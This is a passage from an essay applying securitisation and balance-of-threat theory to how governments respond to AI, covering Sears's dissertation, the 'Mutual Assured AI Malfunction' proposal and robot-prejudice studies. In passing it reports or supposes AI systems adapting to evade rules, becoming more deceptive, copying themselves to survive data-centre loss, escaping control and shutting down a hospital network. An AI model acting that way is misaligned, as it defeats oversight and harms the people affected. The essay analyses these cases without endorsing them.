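Securitisation theory offers a rival explanation for these responses. Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that successful securitisation shows that somebody was persuasive, not that the danger was real. Walt would start with the features of the dangerous power, while a securitisation scholar would ask who was describing the danger, who was listening,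 and whether the speaker wanted to protect a nation or all of humanity.

The political scientist Nathan Sears applied this approach to threats to human survival. In a doctoral dissertation completed shortly before his death in 2023, he asked why states repeatedly fail to take exceptional action against such threats. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. Sears argued that the great powers decide the outcome together because no world government can act for humanity, and that they fail to act when they fear each other more than the common danger.

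He thought three variables determined which fear would win, and all of them were relevant in 2026:

- The stability of the distribution of power between states. China was behind in AI, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought it was close enough to believe that it could catch up.
- The power and interests of the people at home who try to persuade the public. AI company staff warned about AI, while Trump and his officials warned about China. The companies' own commercial interests made their warnings easier to dismiss.
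- The beliefs of political leaders. Trump expected whoever won the AI race to win everything.

At least two of these favoured rivalry over cooperation, and mostly rivalry followed. Sears deserves some credit because he set out his theory before this happened. But Walt's theory can also explain the result, because China was the power that looked most dangerous to Washington.

The two theories differ more over what would change a government's mind. If Walt is right, a much worse incident should make AI look more threatening and lead governments to cooperate more against it. Under Sears's theory, even a terrible incident might lead to very little cooperation if each government could persuade its public that the other government was to blame.

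How people write about AI provides some evidence for Sears's division between national and human security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages by theme in 25 texts from American government bodies, scientific organisations and news outlets. The theme "adversary" coincided with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" coincided with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". The scientific organisations mostly wrote about a danger to all humanity, while the government bodies wrote more about the nation. The sample is small, but it suggests that when American writers discuss enemies in connection with AI, they usually mean human ones.

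Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer that governments manage AI as a risk, using ordinary rules and precautions, because they think this makes lasting cooperation easier than naming an enemy does. This approach seems sensible for most of AI's dangers, but it may be too slow for a system that adapts to each new rule, as the delivery system did when officials changed their documents.

*Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, a later article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, extends Sears's argument using the history of nuclear weapons. Leading scientists called for international control of the atomic bomb soon after its invention, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, countries had organised their defences around the weapons and would have found it hard to give them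 up.

The article also argues that leaders tolerate nuclear deterrence because a catastrophe is unlikely to happen soon. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year. The risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term but about 63% over a century. Each leader gets the benefits of deterrence and leaves most of the danger to later ones. Governments could keep accepting more powerful AI in the same way if each new model seemed only slightly riskier than the last.

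### Threatening each other's AI projects

Governments' fear of each other might restrain AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power could safely let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival would either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. Each power would therefore threaten to sabotage the other's project, starting with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

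An advantage of this plan is that Washington wouldn't have to trust Beijing. But each side would need to recognise when the other was making a bid for dominance, and a mistake could start a war. A huge new training run might give warning of such a bid, but software that gradually took over more of its owners' work would not. The threats would also do little to restrain a rising AI system itself, because a system that had already copied itself elsewhere could survive the loss of a data centre.

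Wang has since become chief AI officer at Meta, which is competing to build AI systems. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to leave their "default path" to avoid one. In Walt's terms, he was warning against bandwagoning.

### Would a common enemy unite people?

Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from another planet. Jackson, Castelo and Gray tested a similar idea with robots in six studies with 3,312 participants, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). When the researchers drew participants' attention to robots taking over jobs, the participants became less prejudiced against other groups and more willing to accept their members as leaders or relatives. In an economic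 simulation, they also divided pay more equally between their own group and others. Thinking about robots seemed to make them see all humans as one group.

Other research from the same year suggests the opposite. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found across 12 studies that people who worried more about automation tended to view immigrants more negatively. Perhaps robots bring people together when they seem alien but divide them when they make jobs seem scarce. Neither team studied machines that gain power of their own. Even people who come to think better of foreigners may not want a foreign government inspecting their country's data centres.

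### Telling balancing from rivalry

Most of what governments did in 2026 looks like rivalry between states or ordinary regulation. The chip controls were aimed at China, and the accord left companies responsible for their own products. Two company decisions come closer to internal balancing. Anthropic agreed to let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI shelved a model that had reportedly become more deceptive, both at least partly because of how AI systems had behaved. The Shenzhen agreement could be the beginning of external balancing or a familiar kind of arms control.

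What a government is willing to give up would help show whether it is regulating an industry, competing with a rival or balancing against an AI system. A government that regulates AI as it regulates medicines gives up some growth. A government competing with China may give up trade, but it will try to keep its lead. A government would knowingly let its rival gain on it only if it feared something else more. For instance, if an escaped AI system found a software flaw that American spies had been exploiting, the United States might tell China about the flaw. Neither ordinary regulation nor rivalry would explain that disclosure.

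If China fell far behind in the AI race and the US government then put much stricter limits on American companies, it would probably mean that fear of China had been holding the government back. If the government did nothing, it would probably mean that its officials had never been very afraid of AI.

The incident channel may provide the first real test. Suppose an American company's agent gets into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts it down. American officials could call Beijing within the hour, hand over the agent's records, and help search for other copies. They could instead fine the company and do nothing more. Or they could say nothing while China prepared to retaliate for what it took to be an American attack.
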